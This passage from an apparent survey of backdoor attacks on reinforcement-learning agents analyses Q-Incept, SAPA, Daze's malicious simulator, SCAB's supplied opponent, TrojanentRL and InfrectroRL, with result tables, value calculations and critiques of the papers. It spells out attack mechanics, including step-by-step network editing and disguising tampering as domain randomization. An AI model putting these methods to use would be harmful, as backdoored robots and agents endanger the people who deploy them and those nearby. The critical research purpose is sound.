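| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 100% (at 0.05%) |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 100% (at 0.1%) |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 60.1% (at 0.1%) |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 89.5% (at 0.1%) |
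| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 30.6% (at 0.5%) |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 53.0% (at 7.5%) |

Q-Incept has the greatest advantage where taking a+ lowers the agent's return. All three attacks succeeded in Breakout, but only Q-Incept succeeded in Frogger. More poisoning also helped Q-Incept wherever it had room to improve, but it cut TrojDRL's ASR in Frogger from 44.0% to 4.4%, as the calculation for forced actions would predict.

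Q-Incept achieved its higher ASR without sacrificing the agent's ordinary performance. At the higher poisoning rates, its benign return was the highest of the three attacks in five tasks. It was lower than the other two in Pacman, where results varied widely between runs, and slightly lower in Highway Merge (14.9, compared with 15.1 for both of the others).

Highway Merge was the hardest task for Q-Incept. It has no negative rewards, and a crash ends the episode at once. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 10 to 40 million in the Atari games, which left little time to train the attacker's Q-network. To test whether the Q-network was the problem, Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker one that they had already trained on the task, and the ASR rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. This attacker also needs access to the victim's task in advance, as BadRL does.

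### How much came from rewriting actions

Q-Vanilla, the version of Q-Incept without rewritten actions, never exceeded an ASR of 5% on CAGE-2, so rewriting actions was essential. Rewriting both gives a+ better outcomes and provides more examples of it. The second effect could matter on CAGE-2, where a+ is to do nothing and the agent may rarely try it because it has many actions to choose from.

TrojDRL's forced actions also provided many examples of a+, but with their real outcomes, and its ASR on CAGE-2 was only 5.6%. Even at a poisoning rate of 2%, its ASR was 5.1%, compared with 98.6% for Q-Incept. This suggests that most of the difference came from the better outcomes Q-Incept paired with a+, although the two attacks also differ in other ways, including how they choose steps.

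Q-Incept changed the stored action on about half of the steps it poisoned. On CAGE-2, the share rose from about 50% early in training to about 87% by the end. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the gap in value between good and bad actions was larger there, and that the agent increasingly chose the good ones. Mismatched records were still a very small part of the data. In Qbert, with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, about 0.15% of all records had a false action. A victim who compared 2,000 random records with the simulator's own log would expect to find about three mismatches.

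A victim with a deterministic simulator could detect the attack by restoring an earlier state, repeating the stored action and checking whether the same next state follows. In Frogger, for example, the stored action might be a move down while the stored next screen shows that the frog has moved up. A check for out-of-range rewards would not expose the attack.

Rathbun and colleagues also tried Q-Incept on DQN agents in Qbert. It reached an ASR of 92.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 88.5% at 1%, with benign returns close to those of a clean agent. Because edits to DQN's long-lived records go out of date, the attacker edited records as the program drew them from the replay buffer for each update. An attacker who could write to the buffer only once, after each episode, could not do this. An attacker could instead keep track of the poisoned records and revise them later, but this would require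 continuing access to the buffer.

### Rewriting actions in offline data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of records and does not act during training. An attacker who can edit the collection can study all of it and change the recorded actions before training begins.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, developed an attack of this kind called SAPA. It does not use rewards, which may be missing from datasets such as recordings of human drivers. The attacker first uses a small set of expert demonstrations to train a scoring function that distinguishes expert actions from poorer ones, then estimates how much each step contributed to its episode's total score and replaces the actions that contributed most.

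SAPA damages the whole policy and has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor attack. In Hopper, it cut the score of an agent trained with the offline algorithm CQL from 106.8 to 23.4. Replacing actions at randomly chosen steps cut it to 31.5, so most of the damage in that test did not depend on which steps were chosen. The choice of steps mattered more in Walker2D with another algorithm, IQL, where the score fell from 109.9 to 25.7 with SAPA and to 62.4 with random steps. He et al. do not report how many actions they replaced.

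SAPA's scoring function may be its most useful part for a backdoor attacker. Q-Incept has to read rewards to find the steps with good outcomes, but expert demonstrations might provide similar information. No experiment has tested this combination, and the attacker would still need a way to break the tie between a+ and the best action.

*CS-GBA* (2026) implants a backdoor in offline agents by poisoning 5% of the data. The attacker uses gradients from the victim's Q-network to find the most harmful actions that still resemble those in the dataset. This requires information about the victim's network as well as write access to the data, whereas a Q-Incept attacker trains a separate Q-network.

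## Control of the simulator with rewards left untouched

An attacker who writes rewards or edits stored actions needs access to the code that handles them, and that code often belongs to the victim. The developer of a physics simulator such as MuJoCo may have no such access. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun et al., ICLR 2026) shows that control of the simulator can still be enough to plant a backdoor. When the agent ignores the trigger, the paper's attack, Daze, punishes it by making its actions random for a while.

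### The malicious developer

In this scenario, the attacker publishes a simulator that the victim downloads to train an agent. The attacker's code can read each action the agent sends, change which action is executed, and write the state it returns, which can include a trigger, but it cannot read or write rewards. The attacker has no access to the stored records or the network and does not know which learning algorithm the victim will choose.

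All the tampering is inner-loop, and the attacker has to program it in advance. A developer who never sees the rewards cannot tune the attack to the victim's task during training, which the attackers in UNIDOOR and Q-Incept do. Daze has only a few settings, such as the poisoning rate β and the length of the penalty, which the developer fixes before release. After the victim deploys the agent, the attacker still has to expose the agent to the trigger.

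### Ordinary, triggered and dazed states

Most of the time, the simulator executes the agent's action and returns the next state. With probability β, it adds the trigger to that state before returning it.

When the agent chooses an action in a triggered state, the simulator compares it with the target action a+. If the two match closely enough, the simulator executes no action and returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again. Rathbun and colleagues call this a null transition. If the two do not match, the simulator discards the agent's action and executes one drawn uniformly at random.

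The agent may then remain "dazed" for several more steps, during which the simulator continues to execute random actions whatever the agent sends. The length of the penalty depends on how far the agent's action was from a+:

number of random actions = k × error, rounded up

Here k is the daze factor, set to 8 in the main experiments. If a wrong move in a video game counts as an error of 1, the agent loses control for eight steps. Where actions are continuous, an action closer to a+ brings a shorter penalty, so the agent can learn to move towards a+ before it has ever chosen a+ exactly.

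While the agent is dazed, its observations carry a second pattern, and φ(s) denotes the dazed copy of a state s. This pattern matters for stealth because, without it, the agent would see its actions fail in states that looked ordinary and could draw the wrong conclusions about those states.

The published description is inconsistent about what counts as a close enough match. The text compares the error with a threshold, while the pseudocode compares k times the error with that threshold. If the attack uses the evaluation's threshold of 0.2, the pseudocode would accept only errors of up to 0.025.

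In the theoretical version of Daze, the penalty's length is random rather than fixed. At each dazed step, the agent stays dazed with a set probability, however far its action was from a+. This version also has no null transition. When the agent takes a+ in δ(s), the simulator immediately executes an action drawn from the agent's own policy for the ordinary state s. A developer cannot query that policy, so the null transition shows the agent s and lets it act instead, though this adds one step.

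### Values in the two-path example

Suppose that the agent has already learned to choose a in Start, and that a null transition earns no reward. With γ = 0.9, its options in δ(Start) are:

| Agent's action in δ(Start) | What the simulator does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a+, in theory | Executes the agent's usual choice in Start, which is a | 9 |
| a+, in practice | Returns Start, where the agent then chooses a | 8.1 |
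| a | Executes a or a+ with equal probability | 4.5 |

The figure 4.5 is the average of 9 and 0. Although a is the right action in Start, choosing it does not help the agent because the simulator ignores the choice. The practical value of a+ is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, since the null transition delays every later reward by one step.

Taking a+ in response to the trigger never ends the episode during training, but it does after deployment, when the environment actually executes a+. Adversarial inception needs a reward change to make a+ better than the otherwise best action, whereas Daze makes the alternatives worse. The gap Daze creates between a+ and the alternatives grows with the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a+ has a value of 99 in theory and about 98 in practice, compared with 49.5 for ignoring the trigger.

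The agent has an incentive to take a+ only once it plays better than chance. Let p be the probability that it chooses a in Start. Taking a+ in δ(Start) is then worth 9p in theory and 8.1p in practice, while ignoring the trigger is worth 4.5 whatever p is. An agent that picks at random has p = 0.5, so the two options are equal in theory. In practice a+ is worth 4.05 at that point and becomes the better choice only when p exceeds 5/9. Daze therefore relies on the victim to train the agent well. This is a small restriction, since few victims would deploy an agent that plays no better than chance, but the backdoor may develop slowly in tasks that take a long time to learn.

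Daze also gives the agent little reason to seek out or avoid triggers, because an obedient agent collects no bonus in triggered states and loses only one step to the delay. In the earlier example, where Entrance leads to Start, a poisoning rate of 1% lowers the value of Entrance only from 8.1 to about 8.09.

### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, following it is worth more than taking one random action and following it afterwards:

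V_π(s) > average over all actions a of Q_π(s, a)

Their Assumption 1 concerns the untampered task M. It requires that for every policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state. Under this assumption, they prove two theorems about the altered task M′:

1. Any policy that is optimal in M′ always takes a+ in triggered states.
2. Any policy that is optimal in M′ is also optimal for the original task in ordinary states.

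The proof compares M′ with a more lenient task in which the agent keeps control of its actions while dazed. The agent can do at least as well in the lenient task, because it could still choose to act at random while dazed. A policy that obeys every trigger never becomes dazed, so it can earn as much in M′ as the best policy earns in the lenient task. A policy that sometimes ignores the trigger has to act at random for a while, so under Assumption 1 it cannot be optimal.

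No policy can beat an optimal one, so Assumption 1 requires the optimal policy itself to be reasonable. This means every state must have at least one action that is worse than the best. The two-path example does not meet this requirement, because both actions have the same effect in Prosper. In the triggered copy of Prosper, obeying and ignoring the trigger are both worth 10 in theory, so an optimal policy may do either. The guarantee therefore does not cover the example, even though the incentive in δ(Start) is large.

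Many real tasks have similar idle moments. Rathbun and colleagues mention an agent that must choose between two equally long routes. They argue that the attack should still work there, because a dazed agent will probably later reach states where random actions do harm. This is plausible if the penalty lasts long enough, but an agent in Prosper never reaches such a state.

Because the null transition delays later rewards, a practical version of Daze needs a penalty that lowers the agent's return by more than the delay does. The theorems do not include this further condition. Consider a task with a single state, in which action a gives a reward of 1 and a+ gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always chooses a has a return of 10. If it obeys a trigger, it receives nothing for the null transition and its return falls to 9. If it ignores the trigger and the penalty is one random action, its expected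 return is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so it should ignore the trigger. With three random actions the expected return drops to about 8.6, and with eight to about 7.2, so obeying becomes the better choice. These figures leave out the effect of later triggers.

### In what sense the rewards are untouched

Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as reward-free, which accurately describes the attacker's access. The attacker doesn't change the victim's reward formula and never sees its output. But the rewards the agent receives still change, because the simulator feeds different states into the formula.

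In Intersection, one of the robot tasks in the Daze paper, a small wheeled robot has to cross a junction after another robot has passed. The victim's formula rewards progress, adds 200 for reaching the far side, and subtracts 100 for a collision. If the simulator turns the wheels at random, the robot makes less progress and may hit the other one. The −100 is then the correct score for a collision that the simulator caused. Daze thus avoids the main weakness of SleeperNets. A detector that flags out-of-range rewards would find nothing, because every reward comes from the victim's own formula. Clipping would remove the attacker's signal only if it also removed the task's own differences between good and bad play.

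In the formal description of M′, a tampered step earns the reward for the action that the simulator executed, but the victim's code has access only to the action that the agent sent. The rewards for these two actions are the same if the reward depends only on the states, as with progress across a junction, but they can differ if it depends on the action itself.

The single-state task is an extreme case. Suppose the victim's code gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent sends a. A dazed agent can keep collecting this reward by sending a, even though the simulator ignores the action. Ignoring the trigger is worth 10 and obeying it is worth 9, so the attack fails however long the agent stays dazed. Most robot tasks mainly reward what the robot achieves, so few would resist Daze completely. But a penalty for commanded effort, for example, would still depend on the action the agent commands, not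 the random one.

### Results on simulated robots

The main experiments used three MuJoCo tasks: Half Cheetah (a running robot), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Reacher (a robot arm). The target action set every control to −1, which made the robots fall over or stop moving. Rathbun and colleagues counted a success whenever every control was within 0.2 of its target. They inserted the trigger on 1% of steps and averaged the results over five PPO training runs. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the benign return.

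| Task | Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | Clean agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% / 1,628 | 20.3% / 604 | 3.3% / 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% / 2,322 | 25.6% / 985 | 7.5% / 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% / −5.1 | 65.5% / −15.8 | 0.0% / −5.3 | −5.4 |

Daze cost the agents little of their ordinary performance. The largest loss was 6% in Half Cheetah, which is about one standard deviation.

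The comparison with the other two attacks is less informative. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for tasks with a short list of actions, and the "C" marks versions that Rathbun and colleagues adapted for continuous control by making the reward depend on the distance from a+. (The printed formula increases with distance, which would reward the wrong actions, but the sign is probably wrong only in print because the adapted SleeperNets worked well on one of the robot tasks.) Rathbun and colleagues set the reward constant c to 5 for both attacks on all tasks, although the best value varies between tasks and much smaller fixed rewards had installed a backdoor in Hopper in the UNIDOOR experiments. The low scores in the table therefore do not show that reward attacks are unsuited to continuous control.

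The trigger was also artificial. Rathbun and colleagues appended a flag to the robot's observation to mark triggered and dazed states. The flag guarantees that these states never coincide with ordinary ones, as the theory requires, and it let them test whether the agent can learn the backdoor separately from whether the trigger is practical. But an attacker could not set such a flag on a deployed robot just by placing an object in front of it.

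Daze tampers with more steps than β indicates, because the dazed steps come on top of the triggered ones. These extra steps made up 0.3% of all training steps in Hopper and 0.19% in Reacher. In Half Cheetah they made up 2%, so the attacker tampered with about 3% of steps in total, compared with 1% for the other attacks. The share of dazed steps generally fell during training as the agent learned to obey. Rathbun and colleagues say that higher poisoning rates did not improve the other attacks and often damaged the agent's ordinary performance.

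They also tested Daze on the same tasks with TD3, an algorithm for continuous control that reuses old records, as DQN does. The ASR rose to between 99.5% and 100%. They attribute this to TD3 learning a value for dazed states and passing it directly back to the action that led there, whereas PPO has to estimate the penalty from noisier returns. Another advantage is that Daze's old records stay accurate, because the practical simulator follows the same rules throughout training, while Q-Incept's edits lose accuracy as the agent's policy changes. The benign return for Hopper is harder to assess, because the paper reports exactly the same return (2,085.4) and standard deviation (287.0) for the clean TD3 and PPO agents.

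### The length of the penalty

Rathbun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and the daze factor k in Hopper, again with PPO. The table gives the ASR.

| Daze factor | β = 0.25% | β = 0.5% | β = 1% | β = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 29.7% | 26.5% | 40.3% | 25.2% |
| k = 4 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| k = 8 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| k = 16 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

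The length of the penalty had much more effect than the number of triggers. The single-state calculation would suggest this, since a short penalty may reduce the return less than the delay from a null transition does. A robot can also recover more easily from one or two random movements than from a dozen.

Inserting the trigger more often did not reliably help the attack. At k = 4, the ASR fell from 89% to 55% as β rose from 0.5% to 2%. This may be because frequent tampering slows the agent's progress on its real task, and a less capable agent loses less from random actions. Only the most aggressive setting, k = 16 and β = 2%, clearly hurt the benign return, which dropped to 1,408. Elsewhere the average ranged from 1,840 to 2,706. Part of this range is noise, since the main experiment's setting appears in both sets of results, with benign returns of 2,322 and 1,926.

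### Results on Atari games

On four Atari games, Daze performed nearly as well as attacks that had full access to rewards. The trigger was a 6×6-pixel checkerboard, the agents used PPO, and the stated poisoning rate was 0.3% for every attack.

| Game | Daze | Q-Incept | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 99.3% | 100% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 99.2% | 95.7% | 100% |
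| Pacman | 99.4% | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |

Dazed steps made up between 0.12% and 0.23% of all steps, a smaller share than triggered steps in every game. Daze had the highest average benign return in three games, but its lead in Frogger was only three points, with standard deviations of about 90 to 105. In Breakout it scored 466, below TrojDRL at 495 and SleeperNets at 490. Rathbun and colleagues nonetheless write that Daze greatly outperformed the earlier attacks in benign return.

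In these results, the other attacks could set rewards outside the reward bounds. When Rathbun and colleagues imposed the bounds in the Q-Incept paper, SleeperNets mostly failed in Frogger and Pacman at the same poisoning rate. Daze always stays within the bounds because it leaves rewards untouched, so an attacker who cannot change rewards at all may do better than one who can change them only to permitted values.

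Breakout was the easiest game for the reward attacks, but Daze had its lowest ASR of the four games there. The difference was larger with DQN agents, where Daze reached 96.5% in Qbert but only 74.1% in Breakout at the same rate. Raising the rate to 1% increased the ASR in Breakout to 90.1%. One plausible reason is that Daze depends on the harm done by random actions rather than by a+, and a Breakout player can often make several random moves safely while the ball is far away. Two games are too few to establish this pattern, but it follows from how the attack works.

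### Baseline figures that match earlier papers

Several of the comparison figures, including their standard deviations, are identical to figures that two earlier papers by the same group reported for different settings. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Figure in the Daze paper | Value | Where the same value appears earlier |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, ASR in Qbert | 88.2% (6.3) | SleeperNets paper, weak attack, rate 0.03% |
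| TrojDRL, ASR in Breakout | 98.5% (2.0) | SleeperNets paper, weak attack, rate 0.03% |
| Q-Incept, return in Qbert | 17,749 (1,380) | Q-Incept paper, rate 0.1% |
| Q-Incept, return in Frogger | 437.9 (10.4) | Q-Incept paper, rate 0.1% |
| Q-Incept, return in Pacman | 457.1 (87.3) | Q-Incept paper, rate 0.1% |
| Q-Incept, return in Breakout | 456.1 (19.7) | Q-Incept paper, rate 0.05% |
| Clean DQN agent, return in Qbert | 13,574 (910) | Q-Incept paper, agent poisoned at 1% |

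The two TrojDRL figures come from the weak attack with c = 1, while the Daze paper lists the strong attack with c = 5. The earlier Breakout test also had a different target action, moving right instead of standing still. Q-Incept's success rates only partly match across the two papers. For Frogger at a rate of 0.1%, for example, the earlier paper gives 89.5% and the Daze paper gives 99.2%, with the same standard deviation.

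Matches this exact are unlikely to come from new experiments. Rathbun and colleagues appear to have reused some earlier results or copied some entries by mistake, but the paper does not explain the matches. The comparison at a uniform 0.3% is therefore unreliable for these entries. The problem also affects the claim that Daze left DQN agents unharmed in Qbert, since the "clean" return equals that of a poisoned agent. The Q-Incept paper gives the clean DQN agent a slightly higher return, 13,724, but using it would make little difference to the conclusion. Daze's own success rates are unaffected because they have no counterpart in the earlier papers.

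### Tests on physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two poisoned agents from simulation to real robots. The Intersection agent controlled a Turtlebot2, and an agent trained on the Waiter task controlled a Fetch robot that had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. Both agents used a depth camera. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling. During training, the simulator varied the trigger's position and size so that the agent would also recognize it under real conditions.

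In simulation, Daze reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.3% in Intersection and 93.2% in Waiter, with benign returns 5% and 11% below those of clean agents. Agents were dazed in 2.3% of steps in Intersection and 1.7% in Waiter, more than the 1% of steps that were triggered. The adapted SleeperNets had a higher ASR in Intersection, 99.8%, but its benign return fell by a third.

The evidence from the real robots is videos and plots of the speeds recorded in two runs per task. Without the trigger, the Turtlebot2 waited for the other robot to pass. With the trigger in view, it began to stop, then accelerated and crashed into the other robot. The Fetch robot normally moved slowly towards the table, but with the foam shape in front of it, it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The plots show that the Fetch drove forward in both cases, so the trigger mainly changed how it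 turned.

These runs show that the behaviour can survive the move to hardware, but they do not give a success rate. Rathbun and colleagues also do not report how a clean agent reacted to the foam shape, which would help rule out the unfamiliar object itself as the cause of the crashes. The test was further limited because the researchers controlled both the simulation and the real rooms, which they matched closely and surrounded with flat walls. A developer who releases a general-purpose simulator would know much less about where the victim's robot will work.

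### Hiding the changes

Robot developers often use domain randomization, varying a simulator's images, physics and actions so that the agent can cope with the differences between simulation and reality. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could present the trigger and the dazed pattern as simulated sensor faults, and the random actions as training for robustness. They did not test whether a victim would notice an attack disguised this way. Large training runs may involve hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, which makes manual inspection harder.

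The null transition could leave a trace that a victim could search for. A robot in mid-stride would freeze for one step, and the victim's records would contain the same physical state twice in a row. The theoretical version would not produce these repeats, but it requires access to the agent's policy.

Defences that remove triggers from a finished agent's observations are especially hard to use when the attacker controls the simulator. One of them, state sanitization, learns from clean observations what normal inputs look like and filters out the rest. A victim whose only simulator is malicious has no clean observations to learn from. The method can fail even with clean data. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues trained a Qbert agent to respond to the distorted remains of a trigger after filtering, and no filter setting then blocked the backdoor without also ruining the agent's play.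 As an immediate precaution against Daze, they recommend simulators whose code the victim can read.

### Environment poisoning without a trigger

Attacks that change a simulator's transitions to control what an agent learns predate Daze. In 2020, Rakhsha and colleagues studied an attacker who wants the agent to follow a chosen policy in every state, with no trigger. One of their examples is inventory management, where market supply and demand determine the next state and an attacker might influence them more easily than the rewards.

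A trigger-free attack cannot hide the unwanted behaviour. In the two-path example, a developer could swap the outcomes of a and a+ in Start. The agent would learn to choose a+ and score well in the simulator, but it would fail every time in the real environment. A victim who tested it there before relying on it would see the problem at once. Daze keeps the agent's ordinary behaviour intact, so the agent would pass the same test.

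The older attacker also needs much more information. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that it knows all the task's rewards and transitions, because it has to calculate how competing policies would perform. They prove that the attacker only needs to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in a single state. With ten states and five actions, this means 40 comparisons instead of nearly ten million. Changing the rewards then becomes a standard optimization problem, but changing the transitions is harder because each change also alters how often the agent visits every state.

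Changing the transitions is not always enough. In the single-state task, the attacker has nowhere else to send the agent, so a+ can never yield more reward than a. The theoretical version of Daze succeeds in the triggered copy of this state only because the agent's reward there depends on the executed action rather than the chosen one. Under the definition used by Rakhsha and colleagues, where the reward depends on the state and the chosen action, Daze changes the reward function as well as the transitions.

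Rakhsha and colleagues show that, for an agent that learns online, the share of steps on which it departs from the target policy can shrink towards zero. This result applies to learners with a proven limit on how much reward they lose while learning, and the deep learning methods in the Daze experiments have no such proven limit. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), gives the attacker control over rewards and transitions together. Daze's attacker does not need to know the reward or transition function in advance, because the agent's own skill produces the good outcome after a+ and random actions produce the bad outcome after any other action.

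## Access through other agents, software components and finished models

An attacker can also reach a victim by supplying something the victim uses, such as an opponent to train against, training software or a finished policy. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) introduces the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack (SCAB), which works through another agent in the victim's environment. Vyas and colleagues developed TrojanentRL, which hides in a software component, and InfrectroRL, which edits a trained network. In *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), the attacker controls the whole of training and hands over the finished policy. Only SCAB and TrojanentRL interfere with the victim's own online training.

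| Attack | What the attacker supplies | When the tampering happens |
|---|---|---|
| SCAB | An opponent or other agent | During the victim's online training |
| TrojanentRL | The buffer that stores recent experience | During the victim's online training |
| InfrectroRL | An edited copy of a trained network | After training |
| BACKDOORL | A complete policy | Before the victim receives the policy |

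### A supplied agent that rewards bad moves

The SCAB attacker controls the behaviour of one agent in a shared environment. They cannot read or write the victim's network parameters, observations or rewards, so all their influence comes from legal moves. The supplied agent switches between four modes:

1. **Winning.** It plays to win, as the victim would expect.
2. **Triggering.** From time to time, it makes the moves that serve as the trigger.
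3. **Observing.** A detector checks whether the victim responds with the target action.
4. **Rewarding.** If the victim does, the supplied agent deliberately plays to lose.

The victim sees the trigger because it sees its opponent. The reward is genuine, because the victim's own code awards points when the opponent plays badly. A detector for out-of-range rewards would find nothing, as with the malicious simulator of Rathbun and colleagues. A check for action mismatches would also find nothing, since every stored action produced the stored outcome.

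The supplied agent has to store its current mode and run the detector, so the attacker must supply more than a plain neural network. A victim who accepts only network weights and runs them in their own code would therefore block this version of the attack.

### What an opponent can make worthwhile

The two-path example has no second agent, so this kind of attacker could do nothing there. Suppose we add a supplied agent that can take the victim's rewards in Prosper, and that a+ leads to one last step in which this agent can concede a point. It does either only if it has just shown the trigger. With γ = 0.9, the values in δ(Start) depend on which of these two things it can do.

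| What the supplied agent does after the trigger | Value of a+ | Value of a |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 |
| Concedes a point if the victim takes a+ | 0.9 | 9 |
| Takes every reward in Prosper if the victim takes a | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0 |

Conceding a point alone is not enough, because the future loss is still 9. Taking the rewards in Prosper by itself produces only a tie. If the supplied agent can do both, the attack works for any γ above 0. After deployment, the opponent concedes nothing and a+ is worth 0 again.

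The last two rows also assume that the victim can connect the lost rewards with the trigger. As with the zeroed rewards in stored records, PPO can do this, but DQN would struggle unless Prosper looked different after a trigger or its network had memory of earlier steps.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studied the limits of this kind of influence. The attacker controls a second agent, called the peer, and wants the victim to adopt a chosen policy everywhere, with no trigger. In the paper's simplest example, the victim and the peer act at the same time. Each can choose one of two moves, and the victim can also pass. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer's move, 0 for a mismatch and a fixed amount r for passing.

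The peer normally makes the same move every time, so the victim learns to match it. An attacker who wants the victim to pass does best by making the peer choose at random with equal odds. Each of the victim's moves is then worth 0.5, so passing is best by a margin ε only if r, the reward for passing, is at least 0.5 + ε. An attacker with write access to rewards could raise r to 1 + ε.

Even finding out whether the attack is possible can be hard in larger tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no method can solve it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. In one of their experiments, the victim manages a warehouse's stock and the attacker controls customer demand. The attack became harder when the victim was a less exact learner and when the attacker controlled the peer's behaviour only part of the time. SCAB's supplied agent can remember that it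 has shown the trigger, which gives it an advantage over this peer, whose moves depend only on the current state.

### SCAB's results

SCAB's best results were in Boxing, a two-player Atari game. The victim, a PPO agent with an LSTM (a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps), took the target action in 91.3% of cases after the trigger, and its average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1. In Pong, the attack success rate was only between 31% and 48%.

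The summary of *Fox in the Henhouse* published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reports 3% data corruption, a peak ASR above 90% and an 80% cut in the victim's return. In Pong, the ASR was about half that peak or less. The 3% is the probability that the supplied agent starts a trigger, which is not quite the same as the share of altered records, because each trigger can lead to further steps of observing and deliberate losing.

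The rules of the two games may explain part of the difference. In Boxing, every punch that lands scores, so an opponent can reward the victim almost at once by letting itself be hit. In Pong, a player scores only when the ball gets past the other player. This can take many steps, which makes it harder for the victim to tell which action earned the point.

Attackers can also work through teammates. In *BLAST* (2025), the attacker plants a backdoor in one member of a cooperative team, whose behaviour makes the whole team fail. The trigger is a pattern of movement by an opponent, but planting the backdoor requires write access to the backdoored agent's reward function. The attacker leaves the other agents' training alone. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) considers agents that learn together by exchanging policies. Several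 malicious agents each hide a fragment of the backdoor in the policy they share, and a benign agent that learns from all of them acquires the complete backdoor.

### A malicious rollout buffer

TrojanentRL puts the attack inside the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that holds recent experience until the next update. The attacker publishes an altered version of this component, and the victim builds it into an otherwise benign program. When a detector in the buffer finds a white pixel in the corner of the screen, the buffer changes the reward to favour the target action.

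Vyas and colleagues compare this attack to TrojDRL's weak targeted attack, and the two have nearly the same effect on the records. They also describe the buffer as changing observations before the policy network receives them, which a normal rollout buffer doesn't need to do. That would give the attacker inner-loop access as well as access to stored data. It is less clear whether the attack changes actions. They describe it as changing rewards instead, but their table of access levels marks actions as modified.

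The backdoor survives retraining with the same software because the compromised buffer corrupts the new network's training records too. On this basis, Vyas and colleagues call the attack completely robust against defences that retrain or fine-tune the policy. This holds only while the victim keeps using the compromised buffer, since retraining with a clean copy would remove the source of the backdoor. The published tests of defences cover InfrectroRL but not TrojanentRL.

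*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) lists TrojanentRL as a post-training attack, but this label fits only InfrectroRL. TrojanentRL's malicious buffer can create a backdoor only while the victim's agent is training.

### Editing a finished network

InfrectroRL needs no training data, no rewards and no access to the victim's simulator. The attacker takes a trained network and builds a path through it that only the trigger can activate:

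1. The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and sets its connections to all pixels outside the trigger to zero.
2. They set each trigger pixel to its highest or lowest value, whichever increases the neuron's output.
3. They adjust the neuron so that it has a small positive output λ when the trigger is present and normally none otherwise.
4. In each later layer, they choose a neuron that receives this signal and make it amplify the signal.
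5. At the output, they connect the path so that it favours a+ and suppresses every other action.

If s_n is the value of a trigger pixel, Δ_n its value in the trigger and w_n the weight of its connection, the first neuron's output is

max(0, λ − sum over trigger pixels of |w_n| × |s_n − Δ_n|)

If the trigger is a single white pixel with the value 1, the weight is 10 and λ = 0.1, the output is 0.1 when the pixel is fully white. At a brightness of 0.98, the sum is 0.2 and the output is 0. The path activates only at a brightness above 0.99, but an ordinary screen with a white pixel in that position would also activate it.

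The method does not depend on the values of the actions. In the two-path example, a still has a value of 9 and a+ a value of 0, yet the edited network chooses a+ in δ(Start) for any discount factor. The attacker writes the behaviour directly into the policy instead of training the agent to learn it, so the attack involves no altered task M′.

The main drawback is that the network loses the neurons the attacker took over. Vyas and colleagues prove that, on clean inputs, the edited policy earns the same return as the original with those neurons removed. They also give an upper limit on the return lost by removing them. That limit covers a fully connected network with one hidden layer, and they leave convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, to future research.

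### Results on six Atari games

Vyas and colleagues compared their two attacks with TrojDRL and BadRL over 150 episodes. Each cell gives the ASR, then the benign return as a percentage of a clean agent's.

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.7% | 97.2% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% |
| Breakout | 26.9% / 94.9% | 89.9% / 95.4% | 29.9% / 97.8% | 99.9% / 100% |
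| Qbert | 32.9% / 78.0% | 49.8% / 75.6% | 31.3% / 89.5% | 100% / 85.2% |
| Space Invaders | 26.8% / 95.5% | 99.8% / 78.7% | 23.5% / 98.0% | 100% / 100% |
| Seaquest | 99.5% / 76.2% | 100% / 92.3% | 96.7% / 75.8% | 100% / 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% / 90.0% | 100% / 95.2% | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 94.4% |

InfrectroRL worked in every game, but TrojanentRL had an attack success rate of only 23% to 31% in three of them. Its 29.9% rate in Breakout is little evidence of a backdoor, because the game has four actions and an agent choosing at random would take the target action 25% of the time.

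Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL as comparable or superior to TrojDRL, but while its benign return was higher in five games, its ASR was lower in four. TrojDRL is also a weak baseline here, because its ASR in this table is much lower than in the original experiments, where it reached at least 99% in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders at the same poisoning rate that TrojanentRL used. Matching these lower figures does not show that the malicious buffer is effective.

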